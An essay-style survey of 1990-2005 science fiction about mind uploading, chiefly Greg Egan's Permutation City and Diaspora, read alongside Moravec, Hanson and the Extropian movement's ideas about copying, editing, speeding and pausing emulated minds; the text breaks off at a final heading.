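# Fiction of uploaded minds, 1990–2005, and the dangers it depicted

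## Uploading in fiction and its transhumanist readers

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which engineers scan a human brain closely enough to build a working model of it, called an upload or emulation, and run that model on a computer. A good enough model would have the person's memories, skills and grudges, and would answer to the person's name. Nobody has done this, and it may never be possible. Between 1990 and 2005 a handful of science fiction writers, chiefly Greg Egan of Australia and Charles Stross of Britain, worked out in some detail what might go wrong in a world where minds are software. Some of their keenest readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain, and a number of them hoped to become uploads themselves.

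### How it would work

In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) narrated an upload as surgery on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of instruments on the exposed brain, measures the top few millimetres, and writes a program that behaves like that layer. A button lets the patient switch between the program and the original tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the cells it has replaced, and moves down a layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

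Robin Hanson, who later became an economics professor, gave a drier account of uploading in the magazine *Extropy* (1994). In his account, researchers first learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state in response to their neighbours. They then take one brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and simulate the whole on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting software, or moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer can do this without understanding what the program does, as long as she understands the language it is written in. On this view, uploading does not require a theory of intelligence, and nobody has to design, train or evolve the mind as they would an artificial one built from scratch.

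Moravec estimated the computing power an upload would need by starting from the retina, which delivers about a million results ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result, so a retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. He multiplied that by 10,000 for the whole brain and got 10 trillion instructions per second. Hanson assumed a figure a hundred times higher. Supercomputers passed both figures long ago, but nobody has uploaded a mind, because nobody can yet scan and model a human brain in the required detail.

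People have long doubted whether such a model would feel anything. Hanson argues briefly in his *Extropy* article that the model must act as if it feels, because it acts as the original brain did, and so many people will believe that it does. This is enough for questions about wages, which depend only on what uploads do, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to undergo the uploading surgery Moravec describes.

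### Four operations, four dangers

Once a mind is a program, whoever controls the computer can copy it, edit it, speed it up or pause it. Four recurring dangers in the fiction result from these operations.

Duplicating an upload produces two people with the same memories up to the moment of duplication and different ones after it. If one of them later commits fraud, the other remembers the same upbringing and marriage but did not commit the crime. Hanson raised this puzzle and thought the law might hold every copy responsible for the acts of any one, with insurance to spread the fines. Theft is worse, because a thief who gets a single file can run it as often as the hardware allows. Hanson imagined millions of pirated copies working as slaves under torture.

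Editing leads to value drift, a change over time in what a mind wants. Moravec gave an example, though he didn't mean it as a warning. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain has hours to consider a falling cup, and gets bored, so it edits its program to delay boredom. Its trains of thought grow longer, so it needs more short-term memory, and then more long-term memory, since a month of events now fills a subjective century. Later it swaps skills and memories with other minds, until most of what it remembers happened to somebody else. Each step seems reasonable to the mind that takes it, but the person who made the first edit might not have agreed to the last. Values can also drift across a population without any editing. If the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for little leave the most copies, their values spread.

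Faster minds could contribute to economic displacement, in which people lose income and power because they cannot compete with cheaper or faster minds. At a thousand times human speed, a year of study takes under nine hours. Speed combined with copying might ruin people, but speed alone would not because, as Hanson pointed out, people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, who at first would be slow humans. In his example, a contract lawyer is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Each new copy slightly lowers the fee for contract work, and she continues until the fee reaches her minimum. By then, many other lawyers have lost their work, and a large share of the remaining contract lawyers are copies of her.

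An upload would not notice being paused, but somebody else decides when to restart it, and competition from artificial minds built from scratch may remove the reason to do so. Suppose a firm runs an uploaded bookkeeper on rented computers, then finds a purpose-built accounting mind that does the same work on a tenth of the hardware. The firm pauses the bookkeeper and never has a reason to resume it. Hanson ended his forecast at about this point, writing that the upload era is over once human-level artificial intelligence runs at a competitive hardware cost. Moravec had hoped for the reverse. He disliked the idea of spending a very long life listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk, and he proposed uploading as the way for humans to keep up with them. The novels differ on whether it would work.

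### The Extropians

Of all its readers, the Extropians, a transhumanist movement centred in California, took this material most seriously. Max More, a philosophy graduate from Bristol, and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, they printed 50 copies. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) defined extropy as a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as those who seek to increase it. An e-mail list followed in 1991. In the essay *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes dates the Extropy Institute to 1992 and its first conference, with Moravec as keynote speaker, to 1994.

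The Extropian movement was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who looked in on the mailing list. He found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, several of whom planned to have their brains frozen at death. One, who went by Jay Prime Positive, said he wanted several bodies and several copies of himself. Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the list drew thousands of subscribers over the following years, and that most people who considered themselves Extropians never met another one in person.

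The circle was also close-knit. Hanson thanked Moravec, More, Jay Prime Positive and the novelist Vernor Vinge, among others, for commenting on drafts of his article, and he traced many of his earlier discussions to the mailing list. Novelists also wrote for the magazine. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists pieces by Gregory Benford and by Charles Platt, whose novel *The Silicon Man* had been reviewed by More a few issues earlier.

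People who thought of themselves as rationalists gave novels this standing partly because the novels were hard science fiction, which, as an essayist in *The American Interest* defined it in 2007, tries to stay consistent with the best science of its day. More applied much the same test to non-fiction. He told McClellan that everything he published in *Extropy* had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility", and he took some pride in the fact that Extropian ideas needed no new physics. A careful novel about uploading could pass that test as well as an article could. The magazine reviewed the two together, with *Permutation City* in the same pages as Richard Dawkins on evolution. *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997), a syllabus for newcomers, included two works of fiction among its ten essential titles and gave fiction its own section beside science, economics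 and philosophy. Egan, Platt and Vinge were all in it. The *Transhuman Page*, a website of the period, also recommended five of Egan's books.

The test is limited because a story can respect physics and still get wages, politics or psychology wrong, and because the novelist chooses the ending. The essayist in *The American Interest* conceded that the genre had never been especially good at accurate prediction, and that it usually advances one or two changes while keeping the rest of the world the same. Readers' preference for optimistic stories could also be an obstacle to warnings. More owned a large collection of science fiction but told McClellan that he did not much like William Gibson, whose books he found too down-beat.

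### Forerunners and main works

Stories about uploading had appeared decades before 1990. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Upload* lists Frederik Pohl's "The Schematic Man" (1969), in which a man encodes himself as a computer program, along with earlier and later stories. The two authors closest to the Extropians were Vernor Vinge and Moravec. Vinge, a mathematics professor, published the novella *True Names* in 1981, about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. In his *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend millennia in suspended time and find the rest of humanity gone. According to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the implied cause is a Singularity, Vinge's term for the point at which machines begin to design machines cleverer than themselves. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) was non-fiction, though parts of it read like a story. More, still writing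 as Max O'Connor, reviewed it in the second issue of *Extropy*.

The main works of the next fifteen years appear below. Most dates come from the encyclopedia, including its entry *Egan, Greg*; the date of *The Silicon Man* comes from Hanson's bibliography.

| Year | Work | Use of uploading |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Greg Egan, "Learning to Be Me" | A device in the skull learns to imitate the brain, then replaces it |
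| 1991 | Charles Platt, *The Silicon Man* | An early novel about scanning a brain and running the result |
| 1994 | Greg Egan, *Permutation City* | Uploads, which Egan calls Copies, run short of computing power |
| 1995 | Robert J. Sawyer, *The Terminal Experiment* | A scientist makes software duplicates of his own mind |
| 1996 | Tad Williams, *Otherland: City of Golden Shadow* | First of four novels that involve a software afterlife |
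| 1997 | Greg Egan, *Diaspora* | Software minds survive a disaster that kills the people who kept their bodies |
| 1999 | Justina Robson, *Silver Screen* | An upload turns out to be part human memory, part alien machine |
| 2002 | Greg Egan, *Schild's Ladder* | Minds run on processors, with or without bodies |
| 2005 | Charles Stross, *Accelerando* | Machine minds take the solar system apart for computing power |

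*Accelerando* is what the trade calls a fix-up, a novel assembled from linked stories, so some readers knew parts of it before 2005.

### Depiction and influence

The text of *Permutation City* shows what the novel depicts, but not whether it changed any reader's mind. The dates in Reboil's contents list show how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Before Hanson's article appeared in 1994, the magazine had reviewed *Mind Children* and *The Silicon Man* and printed essays on uploading by David Ross and Ralph Merkle. An Extropian who in 1995 expected minds to become software could have picked up the idea from any of them. When Hanson wanted to point readers to a fictional treatment, he cited Platt. Even a place on a reading list is weak evidence of influence, since More explained that he had chosen the books because they expressed Extropian ideas, which suggests that the ideas came first.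 Anyone claiming that a book influenced a reader therefore has to identify a belief and give some reason to think the reader would not have held it without the book.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether this fiction influenced its readers' beliefs. Interviews and essays by Egan and Stross can establish what they meant and where they found their ideas, but not how readers interpreted their work. Economic theory from the same years is a useful control, because if a theorist reached a novel's conclusion without the novel, readers could have done so too. Later essays that cite the fiction show that it is still a common reference, but a writer may cite a novel to illustrate a belief that came from somewhere else. A survey can show whether science fiction readers hold different views from other people, but not whether the reading or the views came first. An experiment that assigns stories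 at random can isolate a story's effect on belief, though usually only for a short story and over a short time. Archived messages from the Extropians list can show a named reader using a particular book in an argument on a known date.

The list archive contains about 256,000 messages, according to Boyd Kane, who built a searchable edition and presented it in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. But the public mirror that Wei Dai described in a comment under the LessWrong post *AI Risk & Opportunity* goes back only to 1996, so it omits what list members wrote when *Permutation City* first came out.

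## Greg Egan's Permutation City: minds that cost money to run and can rewrite themselves

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* grew out of a shorter story, "Dust", which *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* published in July 1992. In "Dust", a Copy, Egan's word for an upload, takes part in experiments on himself and arrives at a strange theory of time and matter. Egan spread pieces of the story through the novel and wrote a second plot around them about money, guilt and the politics of living on after death. Millennium published the book in London in 1994, and HarperPrism published an American edition in 1995.

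The novel has four main characters. Paul Durham, a Sydney man who inherited a chain of shops, makes Copies of himself and later sells a kind of immortality to other people's Copies. Maria Deluca, a programmer with too little work, spends her savings on the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simple chemistry. Thomas Riemann, a banker from Frankfurt, manages his fortune as a Copy after his death. Peer, a Copy with little money, passes the time by redesigning himself.

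### Waking up as the Copy

In June 2045 Durham wakes in a sunny bedroom feeling that he has done something stupid. His last clear memory is of a clinic where technicians were preparing to scan his brain. He tries a password, and when a menu appears in the air, he knows that he is the Copy. The original Durham is still outside, living in his flat and spending his money. He is the fifth Copy. The first four swore at their original, complained, and shut themselves down within fifteen minutes by their own clocks.

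The fifth tries to do the same. International software standards require every Copy's environment to include a way out, and using it is called baling out. The rule is not based on rights, because a Copy is not legally a person. Durham finds the icon, ignores the recorded warning, straps on the parachute that appears at his feet and pulls the lever, which comes off in his hand. A letter in the pack from his original explains that he could not afford to throw this Copy away and pay for another scan, so he had someone disable the exit.

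Egan gives the Copy time to work out how he could have done this to himself. Before the scan, Durham calmed himself by thinking about the man who would stay outside, free to go on as before. He also counted on the exit as a last resort. After the scan, the Copy's future was no longer Durham's, and the exit protected the Copy instead of him. The Copy is sure he would never have treated a stranger this way. He shares every memory up to the scan with Durham, who consented to it, but only Durham can change the terms, and the Copy is the one who suffers if he does. The Copy's only leverage is that he can refuse to cooperate, since a sixth scan would cost money.

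In Egan's novel, 98 per cent of Copies are made from the very old and the terminally ill, and 15 per cent of those choose to end themselves, usually within hours. So far, every Copy of someone young and healthy who was merely curious has done the same. Even if the remaining 2 per cent are all in this second group, only about one new Copy in six ends itself. Hlavaty (2019), in *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, a plot summary for a reference work, is therefore wrong to write that most do. The two groups respond differently because of the lives they had outside. A dying woman would otherwise have had no more life at all, while a healthy man of forty-four finds someone else living in his flat when he wakes as a Copy.

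Copies are also easy to run again. The first Copy, made in 2024 from a Boston neurosurgeon named John Vines, took almost three hours of real time to say that this was like being buried alive and to beg for release. Vines switched it off, then repeated the demonstration several times, arguing that an identical run could add no new distress. Durham can't use that argument, because he has run his earlier Copies hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, looking for a distraction that would stop them wanting to bale out. Each change makes the run a new one, with another quarter of an hour of distress.

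Later he runs two identical Copies, one as the subject of an experiment and one as its control. Then he tells the remaining Copy that he has just deleted the other because he couldn't afford both, and asks what difference it makes. He has a point, since the two minds had matched apart from a few brief discrepancies, and no memory or plan was lost with the one he deleted. But they had matched only because he fed them the same sights and sounds. Given different experiences, they would have become two people, and he prevented that to avoid paying for the second.

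Egan later changes what the reader thinks happened in that flat. According to Hlavaty, the "Copy" who went through the experiments was the physical Durham, who had drugged himself and arranged his surroundings so that he would take himself for a Copy. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, published in *Science Fiction Studies*, instead treats him as a real Copy, the first of a living person to survive the shock of waking. Hlavaty's version fits a detail at the front of the book, where a poem made entirely of anagrams of the title is described as having been found in a psychiatric ward on 6 June 2045, two days after one of the experiments. Durham might see no conflict between the two accounts, since he comes to believe that a Copy's experience can continue in another world, where he has a body and remembers the tests.

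If Hlavaty is right, the man with the broken lever had trapped himself in the ordinary sense, and the case for this danger has to rest on other people's Copies. Maria's is the clearest example. Durham is building a private universe for his clients and wants her in it. She takes his money to pay for a scan of her mother, Francesca, and lets him scan her as well, on his promise to leave the Copy asleep unless he needs it. When he does, after seven thousand years of simulated time, the Copy wakes up furious and permanently cut off from everyone she knew. Farnell notes that she too compares her state to being buried alive, and that she can never find out whether her mother agreed to the scan. The original Maria did learn her mother's answer.

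### Seventeen to one

Egan's Copies run slower than a human brain, however much money they have, whereas Moravec's upload ran a thousand times faster. Even the best hardware of 2050 runs a Copy at a seventeenth of normal speed, a slowdown of 17. Riemann, who has this hardware, lives about three weeks for every year on Earth. He tells a visitor that human rights for Copies in Europe are ten years off, and adds that this means another six or seven months for him.

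The ratio also disrupts family life. Relatives can visit a Copy only by slowing down their own minds to match, so an afternoon with a great-grandfather takes half a week, and most relatives send video recordings instead.

Copies who do not own hardware rent it, and they run slower still:

| Slowdown | Who runs at it | Subjective time in one calendar year | Calendar time in one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
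| 17 | Riemann and the other very rich Copies | 21 days | 17 years |
| About 30 | Peer at best, with no simulated body | 12 days | 30 years |
| 67 | Peer and his lover Kate in November 2050 | 5 days | 67 years |

The poorer Copies meet in what Egan calls slow clubs, where everyone runs at the rate of the slowest. A mind that takes two months to get through a day is no use to most employers, so a poor Copy cannot earn the money to run faster. Economic displacement in this novel therefore happens to the uploads, and the fall in wages that Hanson expected from copying never begins.

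The price of running a Copy depends on a market. The QIPS Exchange (quadrillions of instructions per second) sells computing power to the highest bidder, and it moves poor Copies around the planet to wherever processors are cheapest. Peer believes he is in Dallas until Kate tells him that a shift in currencies has just sent them to Tokyo. In November 2050 a group called Operation Butterfly, which works for the governments of South-East Asia, needs to simulate a typhoon in the finest possible detail to learn whether engineers could steer it away from land. It offers six hundred times the most that Maria is willing to pay and gets all the computing power on the exchange. Maria has to wait about fifteen hours to get back to the Autoverse, and the system refunds her fifty-dollar fee. No machine runs Peer for ten hours, and he learns of the gap afterwards from a flat stretch on a graph.

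Peer and Kate disagree about whether this matters. Both belong to Solipsist Nation, a movement of Copies who follow a writer named Daniel Lebesgue and want nothing to do with the outside world. Peer takes the doctrine literally. He argues that somebody who needs nothing from outside can't be harmed by running slowly, so the owners of the machines may as well give each Copy one computation a year. He adds that Copies who cost almost nothing would be in less danger, since nobody would gain by getting rid of them. Kate answers that people at the margin are the easiest to get rid of. She has just lost ten hours and wonders when some government will declare an emergency and take the machines for weeks.

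Peer is right that a Copy cannot feel a pause. But a pause is harmless only if somebody ends it, and Peer cannot make anyone do so. The risk also grows as a Copy runs more slowly, because the outside world must support it for longer per subjective year. At a slowdown of 67, one subjective year requires 67 calendar years of solvent funds, working hardware and governments that leave Copies alone.

Riemann seems to be safe from all this. Before he died he set up a foundation, Soliton, which owns his computer outright, pays its most senior lawyers almost a million a year each and lobbies for better laws. Public relations for Copies have also gone well. Sponsors have a few terminally ill children scanned every year, and somebody has quietly put money into a sitcom about working-class Copies. European campaigners describe Copies as disabled people, a kind of radical amputee, and shout down anyone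 who complains about rich immortals.

Durham visits him and argues that it can't last. The public tolerates a handful of very rich Copies as a freak show. Once scans get somewhat cheaper, executives will buy them too, and the number of Copies will grow tenfold while most people still can't afford to join. Even in secular Europe, most people believe that dying is the responsible thing to do, and they will resent those who refuse. Weather control, which can save tens of thousands of lives, will also need the same processors. Durham predicts that within forty years, perhaps sooner, governments will outlaw Copies, confiscate their trusts' assets and destroy the scan files.

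Riemann has heard most of this before. He expects scanning to become as cheap as a vaccine, and then nobody will be left to envy Copies. He argues that more computers can always be built, and that a Copy may one day do less damage to the environment than the most ascetic living person. He also has good reason to distrust Durham, who is asking him for two million ecus. Egan never settles the argument, because the part of the story on Earth ends in 2052, before either forecast could come true. Still, the slowdown makes Durham's argument the stronger one. Riemann runs seventeen times slower than real time, so forty calendar years are about two years and four months to him. His lawyers would have all forty years to prepare, but he could watch them for only one day in seventeen, and he depends on their loyalty.

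### Peer, Riemann and Durham edit themselves

Every Copy can alter its own mind, and Peer has gone further than anyone else in the book. He uses an exoself, a program outside his conscious mind that can adjust the model of his brain. When he first appears, he is climbing down the side of an infinitely tall skyscraper. He has removed any wish for food, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, and has given himself false memories of having always been descending. He is perfectly happy. When Kate interrupts him, he finds that the descent has lasted seven minutes.

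Peer believes that he is still in charge, and that one witness has persisted through every change of body and personality and takes responsibility for all of it. When Kate asks him to send a duplicate of himself into Durham's new universe, as a stowaway hidden in the code of its city, he can't think straight or make up his mind. He opens a menu of stored moods and presses the one labelled "clarity". In this state he decides that his dread of becoming two people is the last trace of his belief that he is human, and he says yes. It is hard to tell whether clarity helped the undecided Peer reach a decision or produced another Peer who found it easy, and Peer himself can't judge.

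The duplicate ends up in Elysium, as the inhabitants call the new universe, with endless time ahead of him, and he lets the exoself choose his interests. At random intervals it gives him a new passion. In the scene that readers remember, it has made him a woodworker. His warehouse holds 162,329 table legs, and nothing could please him more than to reach 200,000, though he expects the exoself to move him on before he gets there and does not mind. Before that he loved mathematics. He read all the advanced textbooks in the library and proved several important new results in group theory, which no mathematician in the city will ever see. (Eliezer Yudkowsky took issue with this passage in his essay *Complex Novelty*.)

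The workshop is an unusual warning because nobody in it suffers. Peer's satisfaction is real, but the exoself would have attached the same satisfaction to anything, so it isn't evidence that table legs are worth making, and Peer has no other standard to judge by. His values drift without direction, and each version of him approves of itself. Farnell reports that by the end he thinks of himself as an endless series of people connected only by a faint thread of memory, and no longer claims that any of them is the real one. David Hawthorne, the man who was originally scanned, is gone, though nobody decided to get rid of him.

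Riemann goes wrong in the opposite way, by holding on to his guilt. While he was alive he attacked a woman, and she died. His Copy remembers it. The Copy could plead that the man who attacked her is dead, or use his tools to delete the guilt, but he refuses to do either. He will not see himself as "the innocent software child of the dead Thomas Riemann", a phrase Farnell quotes. He had the damage from his last operations edited out of his scan, but he kept an old scar on his right forearm. The version of himself that he sends to Elysium relives the crime repeatedly and cuts a mark into his arm each time, but his body always heals.

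Riemann's reasons for keeping his guilt aren't foolish. Remorse that he could switch off at will might not count as remorse, and Farnell describes the scar as the one mark of identity he has left. A living man with the same conscience would eventually die, but Riemann can't wear out and holds his values perfectly steady, so his punishment has no end. The reviewer for Reactor calls him the guilty banker who sends his cloned self to hell. That description also shows how much he resembles Durham with the parachute, since in both cases one version of a man makes an arrangement that another version has to live in.

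The physical Durham kills himself after launching Elysium, and his Copy lives there for thousands of years. The Copy believes he has had twenty-five lives, counting the earlier worlds he claims to remember, and he is tired of them. He wants one life and one history, even if it has to end. According to Hlavaty, he plans to shut himself down, but changes his mind when Maria asks him to help her explore one more universe. First, he rebuilds himself into somebody who can stand it. Maria can't tell whether he has given himself new strength or has died and left her with a successor who has his memories.

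Durham's edit can be defended in some ways. A doctor treating a suicidal patient also hopes the patient will stop wanting to die, and few people call that killing. Durham chose the change himself, for a reason he could state, at the request of somebody who knew him. But a patient recovers slowly and keeps most of their old habits and opinions, so friends can see one person throughout, whereas Durham changes all at once, out of Maria's sight. Egan has her ask where the line falls between transforming oneself and dying, but he doesn't answer the question.

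### The Lambertians

Durham believes Elysium can exist because of the experiments of 2045. In them the subject counts aloud while a computer calculates the states of his mind. First it describes the whole mind at increasingly long intervals, up to ten seconds. Then it calculates the states in the wrong order. The subject notices nothing wrong, and Durham concludes that experience does not depend on when, or in what order, the calculations happen. He then makes the much larger claim that, if order and place don't matter, any scattered events that could be arranged into a consistent world already are that world to the people inside it. He calls these events dust. On this theory a world needs no machine to keep it running, so he spends his clients' money on a brief simulation of the first moments of an ever-growing universe of computing cells and puts their Copies inside. After he lets the computer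 stop, the Copies go on living in that universe.

In *Simulated Leibniz* (1998), Cosma Shalizi admired the novel but pointed out the flaw in Durham's scheme. If every consistent world already exists in the dust, then Elysium exists whether or not Durham launches it, and his clients have paid for nothing. Shalizi took half a day to argue himself out of the theory, and even then he was not quite sure. Egan himself later had second thoughts.

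The cargo includes a simulated planet. For sixteen years, amateurs had tried and failed to make a simulated bacterium, *A. lamberti*, evolve inside the Autoverse. Maria succeeded one night in 2050 with a strain that had evolved to eat a sugar that used to poison it, and Durham hired her to design the starting conditions for a living planet. Egan notes in his synopsis that growing one would take far more computing power than all the world's computers have, but Elysium has no such limit. Durham wanted the immortals to have something to meet besides one another, and after a few thousand years the planet has produced the Lambertians, insect-like creatures that think in swarms.

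Durham finds that he can no longer pause the planet or slow it beyond a certain point, and then faults appear in the city where the Copies live. He and Maria base their explanation on the dust theory, in which a world lasts only as long as it makes sense. The Autoverse makes more sense than the Copies' surroundings because it follows one small set of rules in every cell, while theirs are a patchwork of shortcuts. The software fakes the chemistry of chewing to make breakfast taste right, and it reduces a picture behind someone's back to a grey average until he turns round. The Lambertians, who know nothing about the Copies, have been working out laws that explain everything in their own world and leave no place for an outside computer. As their account becomes complete, the planet's rules begin to override the rules of everything around it.

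Durham, Maria and two others go down to the planet to introduce themselves as its makers. The Lambertians hear them out but reject the idea, because they already have a theory that works and creators would add nothing to it. The city starts to collapse, and the Copies escape by launching another universe from inside the failing one.

The Lambertians endanger the Copies only by being better at understanding the world that both groups live in. They do not bid for the Copies' hardware, undercut their wages or bear them ill will, so the case is very different from that of the bookkeeper who loses his place to a cheaper program. The catastrophe depends on the dust theory being true, so it gives no reason to expect that real uploads would perish this way. The Copies' conduct is easier to imagine outside the novel. They started an evolution they could not stop, let it run until the creatures' combined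 intelligence had overtaken their own, and were still debating whether to make contact when the faults began. They also assumed that the Lambertians, once contacted, would recognise them as their makers. Farnell sees in this the old story of the creature that turns on its creator, though he notes that the Lambertians do so unintentionally.

### Farnell's reading, and the Copies who stay

Farnell argues that the whole book shows immortality to be unbearable. One of his epigraphs comes from Egan's story "Closer": "Anything's bearable—so long as it's finite." Peer dissolves into a crowd, Riemann mutilates himself and Durham asks for an end, and Farnell concludes that all three choose the death that immortality has denied them. The Lambertians reject infinity on scientific grounds, and near the end Maria's Copy wonders whether immortality is a mirage that no human should aspire to. Farnell connects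 all this with the Copies' lack of bodies. He calls them "non-bodies", beings who have lost the hunger, dirt and pain that give a living person an identity, and so have nothing to keep their identities intact over endless time.

Durham is the best evidence for the view that endless life is unbearable, since he has had as much life as he could ask for and says he has had enough. But in Hlavaty's summary he goes on to the next universe with Maria, and even if the one who goes is a successor, that successor wants to live. On that evidence, a mind that would find endless life unbearable if it stayed the same can remedy this by editing itself, though Egan avoids saying what the mind would lose by doing so.

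The other two fit the thesis less well. Riemann is miserable because he killed a woman. Endless time prolongs his misery, but it began while he was alive, and an innocent Copy would have no reason to share it. His story doesn't simply end in death either. According to Hlavaty, he finally finds his way into a world where he saved her. Peer isn't miserable. Farnell says that he must run out of things to do sooner or later, and cites a warning in the novel about coming full circle. But if Peer loses interest in everything, his exoself can restore it. This means giving up any claim to have been one person, which he does gladly.

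The Copies who bale out on Earth can't be fleeing from eternity either, because they go within minutes or hours. Vines's experiment took place in 2024, so at a slowdown of 17 no Copy could have lived through much more than eighteen months by 2050, and Peer, after twelve years inside, has lived through less than nine months. These Copies leave because they have lost a life that somebody else still has. The old and dying have no such life to envy, and 85 per cent of them get through the first days without baling out. Farnell does not discuss these figures.

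Farnell's argument about bodies conflicts with the book's premise. He maintains that no digital program can fully represent a human being, while Egan assumes for the sake of the story that one can, and gives his Copies nerve cells that respond to coffee. In a fine passage in the opening, the Copy stands in the sun, stretches, and finds that his body does not want to bale out, whatever his mind has decided. This would be a good reply to Farnell if the body were certain to be simulated, but on Hlavaty's account of the twist, it was real.

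Farnell allows that the fate of the Copies remains open and that their next universe may succeed, and he describes Egan's manner as one of "dedicated ambivalence". Maria qualifies her remark about the mirage with three maybes, and soon afterwards she sets off to find out why Elysium failed.

Farnell gives much weight to the epilogue, which returns to the physical Maria on Earth. She has come to mourn Durham in a cul-de-sac that smells of a burst sewer and ends in a painted landscape. She turns away from the painting, and Farnell interprets this as choosing the living body over the fantasy of digital life. But nobody has offered her that choice. As far as she can tell, Durham took a great deal of money from some dead millionaires, ran a program briefly and killed himself that night, and she cannot find out whether anything came of it.

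## Greg Egan's Diaspora: a society of software minds

*Permutation City* ends before anyone learns how long the living would have kept tolerating Copies. In Egan's *Diaspora*, which Millennium published in September 1997, software minds are the majority. They have plenty of computing power, and the people who kept their bodies are the ones at risk.

Late in the twenty-first century, people began to upload themselves in large numbers, in an event called the Introdus. Virus-sized machines dismantled each person's body and recorded the state of the brain as they went. By 2975, when the story opens, humanity has three branches. Citizens live as software in polises, computers that each house a whole society. Gleisners are software minds in humanoid robot bodies. They live mostly in the asteroid belt and think at the old human speed, because they want to stay in touch with the physical world. Fleshers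 still have biological bodies, and include statics, who have left their genes alone, and exuberants, who have rewritten theirs. Kirkus Reviews describes gleisners and fleshers as equally rare.

Each polis has a charter that sets out its purpose, and citizens who no longer agree with it can move to another polis. Konishi lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, and its citizens are devoted to mathematics and have little interest in anything physical. Carter-Zimmerman's citizens study the real universe. Lokhande's citizens run so slowly that they can watch mountains erode.

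### Growing a mind from a seed

In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a readers' thread on the forum of the shared fictional universe Orion's Arm, Rynn (2018) infers that most citizens alive in 2975 never had a body. *Diaspora*, a review by Yee (2000), describes how citizens are created when machines copy a living brain or software simulates the growth of a new one. *Orphanogenesis*, the novel's first chapter (Egan, 1997), follows the second method from start to finish as it produces an orphan, a citizen without parents. Konishi's conceptory, the non-sentient software that creates citizens, makes an orphan about every forty years to try out new designs.

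A citizen grows from a mind seed, a string of a billion fields, each holding one of 64 instruction codes. Konishi's founders wrote the first seeds by translating human DNA into a programming language that imitates brain growth. In some fields, only one code produces a working mind, so the conceptory never changes them. Others, the trait fields, accept several codes with known effects on temperament, taste or fine detail. In the rest, which Egan calls indeterminate, the conceptory has tried only one code and cannot predict what another would do. Parents can have their wishes built into an ordinary child. For an orphan, the conceptory picks a safe code at random for every trait field, then randomises a thousand indeterminate fields.

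The conceptory takes this risk because the translation from DNA lost some human variety, and a polis that never changed its seed might stagnate. It can't safely test a new seed in advance, because fifteen million small programs interact as the mind grows. Usually the only reliable way to predict the result is to run the whole calculation, which amounts to growing the mind.

The mind grows in a womb, a virtual machine that executes the seed. The first instructions lay waves of numbers across the womb's memory until different regions have different patterns. The seed then copies itself into all of them, and each copy runs different instructions according to the pattern around it, much as identical cells in a bud turn into petals or stamens. Some copies send out meaningless pulses, and other programs cut the connections where too few pulses arrive together. The half-built mind begins to request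 data, finds the polis library, and calls up the same picture of a lion repeatedly until it loses interest. It learns to recognise patterns, then to link them. Its output channels feed back into its input channels, so eventually it hears itself think, and its first thought is of a lion chasing an antelope. It is then less than six days old by its own clock, or about ten minutes old by a flesher's watch.

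The orphan still does not know that it exists. It wanders into a public square, where it mimics three citizens, Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca, and notices a fourth whose movements it can predict unusually well. To make sense of the others, it builds a rough model of what each one believes and wants. When it models the fourth in the same way, it finds that this citizen's beliefs match everything it knows itself. Its mind discards the redundant model, and the orphan realises that it is the fourth citizen. By now it has a name, Yatima, from a scene in the library about an orphaned lion cub. (Most citizens have no gender, and Egan uses the pronouns ve, ver and vis for them.) The conceptory has been checking for self-awareness throughout, and on its 5,023rd check it finds every criterion met. It grants Yatima citizenship and hands over the womb, which becomes vis exoself and which no other software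 can interfere with from then on.

Reviewers have disagreed about what to call such a person. Publishers Weekly called the citizens artificial intelligences, whereas Kirkus counted them as humans who exist in digital form. LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump* calls Yatima both an artificial intelligence and a random combination of archived human traits. Nobody scanned Yatima, and ve has no memories of a human life, so on a strict definition ve is an artificial mind built from scratch. But ve grew from a human plan with a few changes, and inherits what people have in common, where an upload inherits one person's past. Hanson's forecast that cheaper purpose-built minds would end the upload era is therefore hard to apply to the polises, because the newcomers are the uploads' own descendants. They also diverge from the human plan slowly, because Konishi makes only one orphan every forty years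 and has made about two dozen, each with a thousand untried codes out of a billion.

Konishi's treatment of failures is harder to defend. Once a mind is self-aware, nobody may alter it without its consent, and the polis enforces this at the deepest level of its software. A citizen who went mad could therefore suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to ask for help or choose to die. To prevent this, the conceptory stops the growth of any orphan at the first sign of a fault. Call to Reason's *A Book*, a largely admiring review, objects that Egan treats self-awareness as the foundation of consciousness, and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that knowing about oneself is no more mysterious than knowing about anybody else. If the reviewer is right, the conceptory may be killing minds that can already feel. In Egan's own chapter, the orphan has a simple stream of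 consciousness well before it has any notion of itself. Self-awareness is a sensible test of who can consent, but a mind can suffer without being able to consent.

### Outlooks

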